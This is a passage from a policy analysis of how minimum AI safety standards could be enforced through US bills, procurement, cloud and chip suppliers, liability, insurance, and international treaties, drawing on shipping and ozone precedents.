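The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes it as voluntary "in name only". *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that in October it was still unclear which models the framework covered. According to the Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Emil Michael, a vice chair of the government's AI task force, has said that the government would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". The Cato Institute also cites reports that the Federal Trade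 Commission, a consumer-protection agency, is investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident.

These measures have mainly reached the leading developers. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies whose releases the government restricted in June, also have the two highest scores in the Future of Life Institute's index. The framework leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), and depends on cooperation that Chinese developers have little reason to offer. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two Chinese model families.

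Testing the most capable models first makes sense because new dangers appear there first. But a lagging developer may reach the same ability months later, with weaker safeguards or with weights that anyone can download. The government could pressure an American laggard such as xAI as it pressured Anthropic. A secret threshold does little to improve practices in advance, however, because a company cannot prepare for a standard it hasn't seen.

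The White House accord does cover xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. On 3 December the signatories agreed to set up an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for controlling their models in place by 31 January 2027, and to "aim" for a board committee to review compliance by then. The deadlines make it easier to see which signatories have done nothing. But the signatories set no date for the auditors to finish their work, as Stan points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026).

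Critics of licensing fear that a government will use it against companies it dislikes. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, argues that a later administration will turn any regulatory choke point into a political tool. The institute prefers voluntary testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body. Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI have given models to CAISI before releasing them.

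The danger is real, and Transformer could not tell whether the action against Anthropic came from concern about safety or hostility to the company. But no licensing law was in force at the time. A statute with published criteria, decision deadlines and a right of appeal would limit the government's discretion as well as the developers'.

### Three federal bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would write such criteria into law. None had passed by December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

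| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What a developer needs before release | No binding federal safety standard to meet | The government's approval | Compliance with government safety standards |
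| Direct limits on the pace of development | No | No | The regulator may set them |
| Republican sponsor | None | None | One |

The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill. Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July with four other members, according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revised version.

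Under the July bill, developers would write plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). A new official would license the reviewers. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary could suspend a company's development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for disobeying.

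This is more than SB 53 offers, because a licensed reviewer could tell the government that a plan is poor. But the power to suspend is meant for emergencies, and a developer could stay well below good practice for years without a catastrophe being imminent. The July bill also used the 10²⁶ threshold, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), so most of the Claude models released in 2026 would have been below it.

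The MONITOR Act would do more to stop a careless release, because developers would need government approval before putting an advanced model on the market. A company that ignored the regulator could not sell its model. But the approval requirement would not cover internal use.

Licensing also strengthens the objection that regulation protects incumbents. If each review takes two months, a large company can keep selling its previous model while it waits, but a start-up whose only product is under review earns nothing. Legislators could reduce this advantage by setting a deadline for decisions and using public money to fund smaller firms' tests.

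The history of SB 53 is some evidence against the idea that established companies see such laws as benefiting them. Anthropic supported the bill, but the California Assembly's analysis lists two business groups that opposed it outright and three others, including the state Chamber of Commerce, that opposed it unless amended. McCandlish also expects the lower threshold that Anthropic recommends to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because Anthropic trains its models more efficiently. The added burden would be small, though, if the law required only what Anthropic already does.

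A rule that every model must be tested before release also depends on having enough testers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which reviews an earlier blueprint, says such a rule is only as binding as CAISI's capacity to test allows. If five developers each release eight models a year and CAISI can test 20, half the models either wait or are released untested. The institute suggests that with roughly five frontier developers, the government might test faster and more independently than a private testing industry, which does not exist yet.

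Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal or external use. The models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. CAISI could also limit how fast capabilities or the inputs to development grow. Hashim and colleagues think this power would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

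Of the three, only the SAFE AI Act would clearly require a set level of safety for internal use as well as release. It therefore comes closest to a true minimum standard, but the objection that standards are premature also applies to it most strongly. If CAISI chooses a bad test, every developer will spend money training its models to pass it instead of improving safeguards. Evaluators who work inside the companies would at least have a chance to notice this.

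Amodei has asked for much of what the draft contains. He wants risk assessments before new training and internal use, mandatory testing by the government or licensed organisations, and evaluators inside the companies, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic can take these steps alone, but he thinks only a law can ensure that other developers take them too.

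### Federal override of state laws

A federal law can lower the minimum if it replaces stronger state laws. The Great American AI Act, the draft that led to the FRONTIER Act, would have imposed a renewable three-year suspension of state laws on how companies build AI models. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but judged it harmful on balance because it overrode so much state law. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the suspension.

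The narrower July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports for frontier models, but generally left states free to regulate how people use AI. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supported it. Trahan's November revision would let more protective state laws stand, and neither of the other two bills would override them. Zvi reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also opposes a broad override and wants federal law to set a minimum that states can build on.

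The main argument for a federal override is that companies would otherwise have to comply with fifty different laws. So far, the state laws have hardly differed. New York rewrote its Act to match California's, and a Utah bill used the same thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on safety frameworks that companies write and publish. The argument will be stronger if states begin to require different tests for the same risk. Congress could then prescribe one common test and still let states demand better security or more frequent audits.

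Opposition to state laws can leave a state with no standard at all if no federal law replaces them, as happened in Utah. The Utah bill passed a House committee without a dissenting vote in early 2026, but died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed".

Democrats will control Congress from January 2027 and may get help from sceptical Republicans, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), though Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry. The SAFE AI Act would almost immediately give the commerce secretary emergency powers to halt development. Most of its requirements would take effect 18 months after it became law, so developers would not have to meet them until July 2028 even if it were enacted in January 2027.

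## Pressure from chip suppliers, cloud providers, customers and insurers

A developer that ignores pledges and escapes most safety laws still needs chips, computing power, paying customers and protection against lawsuits. The companies and governments that provide these can refuse to deal with a developer whose safety practices are inadequate. Similar pressure worked in oil shipping. Tanker owners widely ignored limits on pollution at sea, but nearly all installed expensive pollution-prevention equipment because they could not do business without it.

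### Why tanker owners followed one rule and ignored another

After delivering their oil, tankers used to fill some of their empty cargo tanks with seawater as ballast and wash out the others. About 0.4% of the cargo, or some 400 tons on an average voyage, stayed in the tanks and mixed with the water. Captains pumped the mixture overboard, which put a million tons or more of oil into the sea each year, according to Mitchell's *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* (1995).

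MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, limited these discharges in the open sea to 60 litres of oil per mile and 1/15,000 of the ship's cargo capacity per voyage. It also required large tankers built after 1982 to have separate tanks for ballast water and a system for washing the cargo tanks with crude oil instead of seawater. Older large tankers needed at least one of the two.

The equipment was the more expensive requirement. Separate ballast tanks added $5 million to the cost of a tanker and $1,500 to each voyage, with no benefit to the owner. Careful handling could have reduced discharges and saved about $17,000 worth of oil per voyage, though the saving went to whoever owned the oil, who was not always the shipowner. Yet Mitchell (1994), in *Regime design matters*, found far higher compliance with the equipment rule. The compliance figures in the table come from his research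 as cited by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*

| | Limits on discharges | Required equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Discharges 3 to 30 times the legal limit from 1954 to 1978 | "Almost perfect" |
| Chances to break the rule | About 300 in a tanker's life | One |
| Who could notice | Sea and air patrols, or inspectors in oil-exporting ports | Builder, certifier, insurer, inspectors in any port |
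| Penalty | Average fine never above $7,000 | No certificate, no insurance, possible detention in port |

If a tanker lacked required equipment, the shipyard, the insurer and the classification society, a private body that inspects and certifies ships, would all know before it sailed. Mitchell's article, reprinted in *International Law and International Relations*, quotes a Shell manager who said that tankers "cannot get insurance without certification, and can't get certification without compliance". Fourteen European countries also checked pollution certificates in their ports, including several that had voted against the equipment rule. Between 1984 and 1990 the share of missing or inaccurate certificates fell from 9% to 1%.

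Illegal discharges were much harder to punish. A patrol might find an oil slick but not the ship that left it. For discharges on the high seas, the country where the ship was registered had to prosecute, and a strict country risked losing registration fees to a lax one. Port and coastal states convicted and fined fewer than a third of the violators they detected.

Few countries detained tankers for lacking the equipment. Detention cost the owner about $20,000 a day, so a tanker would have had to be held for 250 days for the detention to cost as much as the ballast tanks. Losing insurance and access to the richest markets was probably the stronger threat. The inspections also reassured owners who complied that their competitors had paid for the equipment too.

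Downs and colleagues argue that compliance with treaties is often high because the treaties require little, and that expensive duties need enforcement. They disagree with scholars who think that openness and practical help are usually enough to make countries keep agreements. If Downs and colleagues are right, public scores may be enough to get AI developers to publish safety reports but not to install expensive safeguards.

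The nearest AI equivalents of ballast tanks are secure storage for model weights and systems that record and monitor what a model does. An inspector could check these before training starts, which is easier than checking millions of conversations afterwards. But a developer can switch off a filter in minutes, which is much easier than removing a ballast tank, and no known equipment makes a model safe. Classification societies could add one more item to their long inspection checklists, while AI has few experienced auditors and no agreed checklist. A model can also reach users over the internet from almost anywhere, whereas a tanker has to enter a port.

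### Chip makers and cloud providers

NVIDIA supplies most of the chips that developers train on. It knows who buys them and how many, but not necessarily what the buyer will do with them, and it has little control over chips it has already delivered. If NVIDIA refused to sell to a developer with poor safety practices, the developer could keep training on its old chips, buy through an intermediary, rent from a cloud provider or try another chip maker. The refusal would hurt the developer more with each new generation of chips. But NVIDIA has no commercial reason to turn away a large customer, and US controls on chip sales to China depend on the buyer's country, not its safety practices.

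Cloud providers are better placed to notice a large training run, because they operate the machines and charge for their use. At the H100 speed used earlier, 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million chip-hours, or 30,000 chips running for just over three months. A provider would notice an order that large but might not know who was behind it or what they were training.

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed checks modelled on those banks carry out. A provider with enough chips to exceed a set threshold would verify each customer's identity and ultimate owners and keep records. The government could also define high-risk profiles and require providers to report customers who matched them. The checks would mainly inform the government, which could use other legal powers to restrict service.

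A developer could get round this by splitting its training among providers. If it rented 10,000 chips from each of three companies, each would see only about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations, a third of California's threshold. A regulator could add up the total if it received all three reports. Splitting makes training harder, because distant data centres have to exchange data throughout. A developer that trains as efficiently as Anthropic may stay below the threshold without splitting its training. Providers also cannot tell from chip-hours alone whether a customer is training a model or using one to answer questions.

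The US government has moved away from some of this reporting. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to tell the government about their largest training runs, and in January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that cloud providers identify their foreign customers and report those customers' large training runs. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The 2024 proposal would not have helped much with an American laggard, because its reports concerned foreigners.

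Cloud providers are also poorly placed to judge developers' safety. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, so they would be deciding whether to serve their partners' competitors. If they agreed to refuse a developer, a court might treat the agreement as an illegal boycott. A law prohibiting them from hosting large training runs without an independent safety certificate would deal with both problems, provided someone could issue a meaningful one.

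### What buyers can require

A business that buys AI models can ask for the safety report, the results of outside tests, and confirmation that the testers examined the version on sale. If the answers are poor, it can buy from someone else. The buyer loses little by switching when several models are equally good. However, most businesses care mainly about harm to themselves.

Buyers have more influence if they ask for the same thing. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $50 million a year, and each of two large customers brings in $40 million in annual profit. The developer would rather lose one customer than pay for the safeguard, but if both customers insist on it, complying is more profitable. Separate questionnaires with different demands would not create this incentive.

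The developer could also install the safeguard only in the version it sells to those customers. That might protect their data, but it would not stop a terrorist from using the public version. A contract meant to reduce that risk has to cover every comparable model the developer offers.

Governments have more reason than businesses to protect third parties, and they already attach conditions to what they buy. In July 2025 Trump ordered US agencies to buy only language models that met standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order did not require testing whether models could help with weapons or lead to loss of control. That same month the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. xAI received its contract days after releasing Grok 4 without a safety report. A Senate bill would require the Pentagon's large AI suppliers to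 report incidents, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A powerful buyer can also push a developer to remove limits on how its model is used. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers. In September 2025, the Pentagon insisted on being able to use the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

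On 4 March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which barred defence contractors from using its technology in their work for the department. The government had never before publicly applied such a label to an American company, according to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's executives said the designation could cost the company billions of dollars.

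The government argued that Anthropic's restrictions left the military unsure how it could use Claude and might disable its systems during an operation. It said it acted because Anthropic refused its contract terms, not because of the company's views on AI safety. Anthropic replied that the designations were retaliation for those views and that it had no chance to respond beforehand. It challenged each designation in a different court.

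| Date in 2026 | Law at issue | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Law on military information systems | California judge blocks the designation for the time being |
| 8 April | Law that could extend the ban to civilian agencies | Washington appeals court refuses to suspend the designation |
| August | Law on military information systems | California judge strikes down the designation as a violation of free speech |
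| 25 September | Law that could extend the ban to civilian agencies | Washington appeals court upholds the designation, 2–1 |

The federal appeals court majority in Washington found enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

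On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) judged a rehearing likely because, since 2018, the court had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive.

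The Pentagon has a fair reason to avoid software that might refuse a task mid-operation, but it could have chosen another supplier. Its designation also restricts what contractors may use, which makes a usage limit much more expensive for the developer that imposes it. If the September ruling stands, other developers have a reason to accept every lawful use before the government asks.

The dispute was about how the military may use a model, not about testing or the security of weights. The government used its buying power only against usage limits, but a government could reject those limits and still require its suppliers to meet a high standard for testing and security.

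### Liability for harm

If courts make developers pay for the harm their models cause, developers have a financial reason to protect people who aren't their customers. Victims usually have to show that the model contributed to the harm and that the developer was at fault. This is easier for someone with a record of a chatbot's advice than for victims of an attack planned with an unknown model.

US law has long shielded websites from liability for most of what their users post. AI companies may get less protection because their models help create the content, according to a Moody's report cited in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Several already face lawsuits over suicides and murders that their chatbots allegedly encouraged. EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt rules that treat software as a product, so people harmed by a defect won't have to prove negligence.

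Even perfect courts could not make a company pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $500 billion of harm. The expected harm is $5 billion a year, but the company's own expected loss is only $200 million. A safeguard that removed the risk for $1 billion a year would save society much more than it cost, but the company would lose money by paying for it. Liability is therefore likely to influence a rich company such as Google more than a start-up with few assets.

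### Insurers that exclude AI

An insurer that might have to pay for an accident has a reason to examine the developer first. It can charge careless developers more or refuse to cover them. Some insurers already test AI systems in simulations before writing a policy, which amounts to a partial audit.

But the cover on offer is far smaller than the possible losses. Hindustan Times reports that insurers put the biggest developers' potential liabilities in the tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models, which is 0.5% of a $10 billion claim. The head of Testudo, a British AI insurer, said that cover on the scale the largest developers want doesn't exist.

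Many insurers are trying to reduce their exposure instead. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the US market, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest, described in National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*, removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising claims from a company's general liability policy. According to aicentral's *The coverage gap*, the insurers AIG, WR Berkley and Great American have asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has called such exclusions a "backward step" and will advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposes them.

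Cyber insurers, by contrast, have added cover for AI, often with low limits. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) gives the example of a $5 million policy that pays only $500,000 on an AI claim. Insurers mainly fear that one faulty model could cause losses at thousands of companies at once. An executive at the broker Aon said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 related claims.

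Insurance exclusions may still put some pressure on developers, because a business whose policy no longer covers AI errors has more reason to choose a reliable model or ask the developer to share the losses. But this pressure again favours safety that the customer wants for itself.

A few insurers tie cover to a safety standard. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up co-founded by a former Anthropic employee, has published a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1 and combines insurance with audits against it. This is the closest AI equivalent to a tanker's certificate, but it mainly concerns the agents that businesses use, not a frontier developer's security or its tests for weapons risks.

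The larger difference from shipping is that an AI developer can operate without this insurance. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act do not require it, and the richest companies can pay many claims themselves. A law could require cover, as US law does for nuclear reactors, but if no insurer offered enough, the requirement would amount to a ban. Some people in the industry want the government to pay the largest claims. That would make insurance easier to buy, but it would give developers and insurers less reason to prevent the worst accidents.

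David Sacks, a member of the White House's AI task force, suggested that insurers could help enforce the White House accord. An insurer might in some cases refuse to cover executives' personal liability if staff had reported a safety problem internally. This would give executives a strong reason to fix reported problems, but it could also tempt them to discourage staff from reporting in writing, so staff who do would need strong protection.

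### Companies that own their data centres

A cloud provider cannot stop a training run in a data centre it does not control. xAI, Meta and Google all own large data centres, so this most direct form of pressure works best on smaller developers. The table gives a rough assessment of how much each kind of pressure could affect different companies.

| | Developer that rents its computing power | xAI | Meta | Google |
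|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | Indirect, through the cloud provider | Strong for new chips | Strong for new chips | Weaker, because it designs its own chips |
| Cloud providers | Strong, can stop training | Moderate, can stop selling its models | Weak | Weak, because it is a cloud provider itself |
| Business and government buyers | Strong if it sells mainly to them | Moderate | Weak, because most of its income is from advertising | Moderate |
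| Liability | Weak if it has few assets | Strong for traceable harm | Strong for traceable harm | Strong for traceable harm |
| Insurers | Moderate if investors insist on cover | Weak | Weak | Weak |

Cloud providers can still influence xAI because they sell models as well as computing power. Microsoft began offering xAI's Grok models to its cloud customers in May 2025. It could refuse to list any new model that didn't have a safety report on the day of release. Without a listing, xAI could still sell directly to the public, but it would lose an easy way to reach large businesses.

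Google is harder to pressure through its suppliers. It designs its own AI chips, and the companies that manufacture them know even less about its safety practices than a cloud provider would.

A law could cover all three companies by treating the owner of a large data centre like a cloud provider and requiring it to report its own training runs. These reports could be false, as could the logbooks in which tanker captains recorded their own discharges. A regulator would need to compare them with chip makers' delivery records and the data centre's electricity use, and send inspectors when the figures did not match.

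## Reaching developers in other countries

American regulators can inspect a data centre in Memphis but not one in Guizhou, so a national minimum standard leaves many foreign developers free to do less. Opponents' main argument against having any standard is that if American companies must pay for safeguards that Chinese companies can skip, the developers with the weakest protections will take the lead. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

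The strength of this argument depends on how long a standard delays American developers. Chinese developers are an estimated six to seven months behind. If every new American model has to wait a month for tests, but its developer can train the next one in the meantime, the gap between released models shrinks by one month and then stays there. If all work has to stop during the tests, the lead shrinks by another month with each generation and is gone after six or seven generations. Fear of China is therefore a much better argument against a pause by the United States alone than against testing before release. The argument also assumes that Chinese developers face no comparable rules, which is only partly true.

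### What China requires of its developers

China regulates chatbots more closely than the United States does. Since August 2023, companies have had to assess the security of any generative AI service that could influence public opinion, and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering it to the Chinese public. No American statute requires this.

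A Chinese technical standard from 2024 sets pass marks for the assessment. The company must write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the answers it samples must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. These numbers give a regulator something to check, which xAI's promise to keep risks "acceptable" does not.

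But the tests mostly measure content. The 31 risks include opposition to the political system, discrimination and violations of privacy, but not loss of human control or help with a biological weapon. The registration rules also do not apply to models that a company uses only internally or offers only abroad.

China's official guidance covers more than its binding rules do. The second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, lists loss of control and the misuse of AI for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons as risks, but it sets no penalties. In December 2024, DeepSeek, Alibaba and 15 other Chinese companies signed voluntary commitments that include red-teaming and having a dedicated safety team, but no outside body checks whether the companies keep them.

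The most detailed Chinese framework for severe risks comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, which published it with Concordia AI in July 2025. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that a model must not cross. The laboratory tested Chinese and foreign models and found none past a red line, but it could not rule out that most had passed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. China therefore has people who can run such tests, but DeepSeek and Alibaba still have no duty to run them and act on the results.

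Some Chinese companies have helped write similar advice. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which lists contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent, MiniMax and Huawei, recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment wherever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. It also recommends that developers set capability thresholds in advance and keep the ability to shut a system down. The report states that it does not represent the position of any contributor or country, so it is weak evidence of what these companies do.

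China regulates its AI developers but leaves them mostly free to do as they like about catastrophic risk. It could change that fairly quickly through its registration system. If the regulator added a test of whether models help with biological weapons, every company offering a public chatbot in China would have to test its model.

### Market access on condition of compliance

A country can apply its own standard to any foreign developer that wants to sell there, as the EU does with its AI Act. The regulator can test the model on sale, so it doesn't need the home government's consent or a way to find hidden data centres. It mainly has to verify that the model on sale is the version the developer tested and that the safety documents are accurate.

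Documents about a developer's internal conduct are the hardest to verify from abroad. The European Commission can ask a company in Hangzhou how it protects its model weights, but it cannot search the company's offices. It could bar the model from sale in Europe until a trusted auditor has visited. The company would agree to a visit only if European sales were worth more to it than the cost of complying and the risk to its secrets.

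Companies sometimes give up European customers. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models in the EU because of regulatory uncertainty. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, after the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. If a developer leaves Europe, Europeans are better protected from its models' unreliable answers, but not from a pathogen that someone else makes with the help of those models.

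Making safety practices a condition of market access works best on companies that already earn a lot abroad and against harm that falls on customers. It also weakens the argument that a national standard handicaps domestic companies. If the United States required safety tests for every frontier model sold there, a Chinese developer would have to pass them to compete for American customers, though not for customers elsewhere.

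### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that countries combine their market power. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify countries whose laws meet them and whose regulators enforce them. Members would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export AI chips to those countries.

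Civil aviation already works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety standards, and national authorities apply them to their own airlines. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country does not meet the standards, it can stop that country's airlines from operating in the United States. China recognises foreign flight crew licences only if they meet the same international standards.

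In one version of the proposal, each country would have to license three things:

- Developers would need a licence for any model above a set amount of training. The suggested example is 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold and low enough to have covered DeepSeek-V3.
- Companies that train such models would need a licence that depended on their security and their past compliance.
- Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would have to account for every chip, report frontier training, and refuse to serve unlicensed developers.

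Trager and colleagues suggest certifying a country only if it enforces the trade restrictions on uncertified countries. Each country would usually rather have others bear the burden of punishing a violator. Under this rule, a member that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate. The rule would also make the system fragile, because the departure of one large market could lead others to leave in turn.

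The organisation would have to verify that each country has adopted the standards and enforces them. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) notes that existing bodies for aviation, shipping and money laundering monitor countries' rules and, in some cases, their enforcement. But few countries could pass a demanding test today. Of the 24 that the World Internet Conference assessed, fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents.

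The design's biggest weakness is that each country with leading developers would inspect its own. Trager and colleagues propose this to protect trade secrets, because international inspectors could learn how to build the models. The United States would then have to rely on a Chinese agency's account of DeepSeek, and China on an American agency's account of OpenAI. Trager and colleagues concede that the great powers have less shared interest in regulating AI than in regulating aviation or stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

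Their proposal also leaves out AI that governments build for their armies and intelligence services. Outsiders would struggle to judge the rules for such AI anyway. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) excludes defence from its survey because many of the rules are unpublished, which makes it hard to tell whether a country has secret rules or none.

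### Why the Montreal Protocol drew countries in

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best precedent for using trade to bring countries into an agreement. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It took effect in January 1989, after at least 11 countries or regional bodies with two-thirds of estimated world consumption of them had ratified it. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

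The minimum membership requirement, which works like the conditional pledges between companies, was not enough on its own. Scott Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, points out that the Kyoto Protocol on climate change had a similar condition but did little to change countries' behaviour. Kyoto did none of the three things he argues a treaty must do at the same time: get countries to join, make them comply, and require a substantial change in behaviour.

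The Montreal Protocol's main incentive for joining was a ban on trade with non-members. Its text (*Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, UK Treaty Series, 1990) required members to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. From 1993, members could no longer subtract exports to non-members when calculating their consumption. A country that produced 100 tons and sold 20 to a non-member would count as consuming 100 tons, not 80.

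Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes how the market open to outsiders shrank as more countries joined, until staying out made little sense. The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose a country's developers make $10 billion a year in profit abroad, and meeting a treaty's standard would cost them $3 billion. If members account for a fifth of that profit, staying out costs $2 billion, so the country stays out. Once their share passes 30%, joining is cheaper. If the developers make only $4 billion abroad because most of their customers are at home, the share has to pass 75%. A treaty without either the United States or China might never reach that share.

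Members never had to impose the Montreal Protocol's trade ban, because the threat was enough. Barrett thinks countries believed the threat because carrying it out would have served the members' interests. Without a ban, production could have moved to countries outside the treaty, which would have undone the members' cuts and taken business from their companies. A similar threat in an AI treaty would be somewhat credible too. Developers that had paid for safeguards would want their governments to keep out competitors that had not, although customers would lose access to cheaper models.

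The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries help as well as threats. Developing countries that used little of the ozone-depleting chemicals could delay their cuts by ten years, and from 1990 a fund paid for by rich countries covered their compliance costs. The fund had received $2.27 billion by July 2007. Members could also tighten the cuts by a two-thirds majority, provided that majority accounted for at least half of all members' consumption of the chemicals. The decision then bound even the members that had voted against it. An AI treaty would need a similar voting rule, because a standard that required unanimous consent for every change would soon be out of date.

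Conditions for protecting the ozone layer were unusually good, however. Every country stood to lose from its destruction, and replacing the chemicals that damaged it was fairly cheap. The companies that made those chemicals were also best placed to sell the replacements, whereas an AI developer that adds a bioweapons filter gets no new product to sell.

The negotiators also had less success with goods made *using* the chemicals but not containing them. Experts judged a ban on those goods impracticable, and members never adopted one. This is a serious problem for the broad import ban that Trager and colleagues propose, because a customs officer can test a refrigerator for CFCs but cannot tell whether an uncertified AI model helped to design it. Members of an AI agreement would probably have to limit their ban to AI models and services themselves.

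Barrett adds that severe penalties can backfire. Countries may weaken a treaty's duties to avoid the penalties, and a trade ban that others see as unfair can start a trade war. He recommends separate agreements for separate parts of a problem, each with enforcement that suits it. For AI, countries might start with a treaty on reporting large data centres and leave limits on training, which are harder to agree on and check, for a later one.

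### Whether inspectors can monitor chips and data centres

Members of the Montreal Protocol reported how much of each chemical they produced, imported and exported. The nearest equivalent for AI is advanced chips, which few companies can make. The table shows how many NVIDIA H100 chips a developer needs to finish a training run in 90 days, assuming the speed used earlier and about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling.

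| Operations used in training | Chips | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | About 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ | About 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts |
| 3.3 × 10²⁴ (DeepSeek-V3) | About 1,100 | 1.5 megawatts |

Another country could probably use satellite images, chip deliveries and electricity records to find a site that uses 45 megawatts, but a site that uses 4.5 megawatts looks like many ordinary data centres. This matters because many leading models, including most of the 2026 Claude models, fall below the table's top row. Newer chips need less electricity for the same work, so large runs will also become easier to hide.

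Finding a data centre does not reveal what its chips are doing. Trager and colleagues want regulators to be able to check that a project ran on the hardware its developer declared, and cite a method Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in its memory. The developer would keep a record of its training, and inspectors would repeat small parts of it to see whether the snapshots matched. If 1% of the chips held evidence of a secret run, inspectors who checked 300 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

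This only works if inspectors know where the chips are and can trust the snapshots. The millions of chips already in use were not built for it, and no international register records who owns them. Even a perfect system would show the size of a training run but not how safely the company behaved.

| Design | What someone has to verify | What monitoring chips can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Market access | The model on sale and the developer's documents | Little, except to show that a model is above a threshold |
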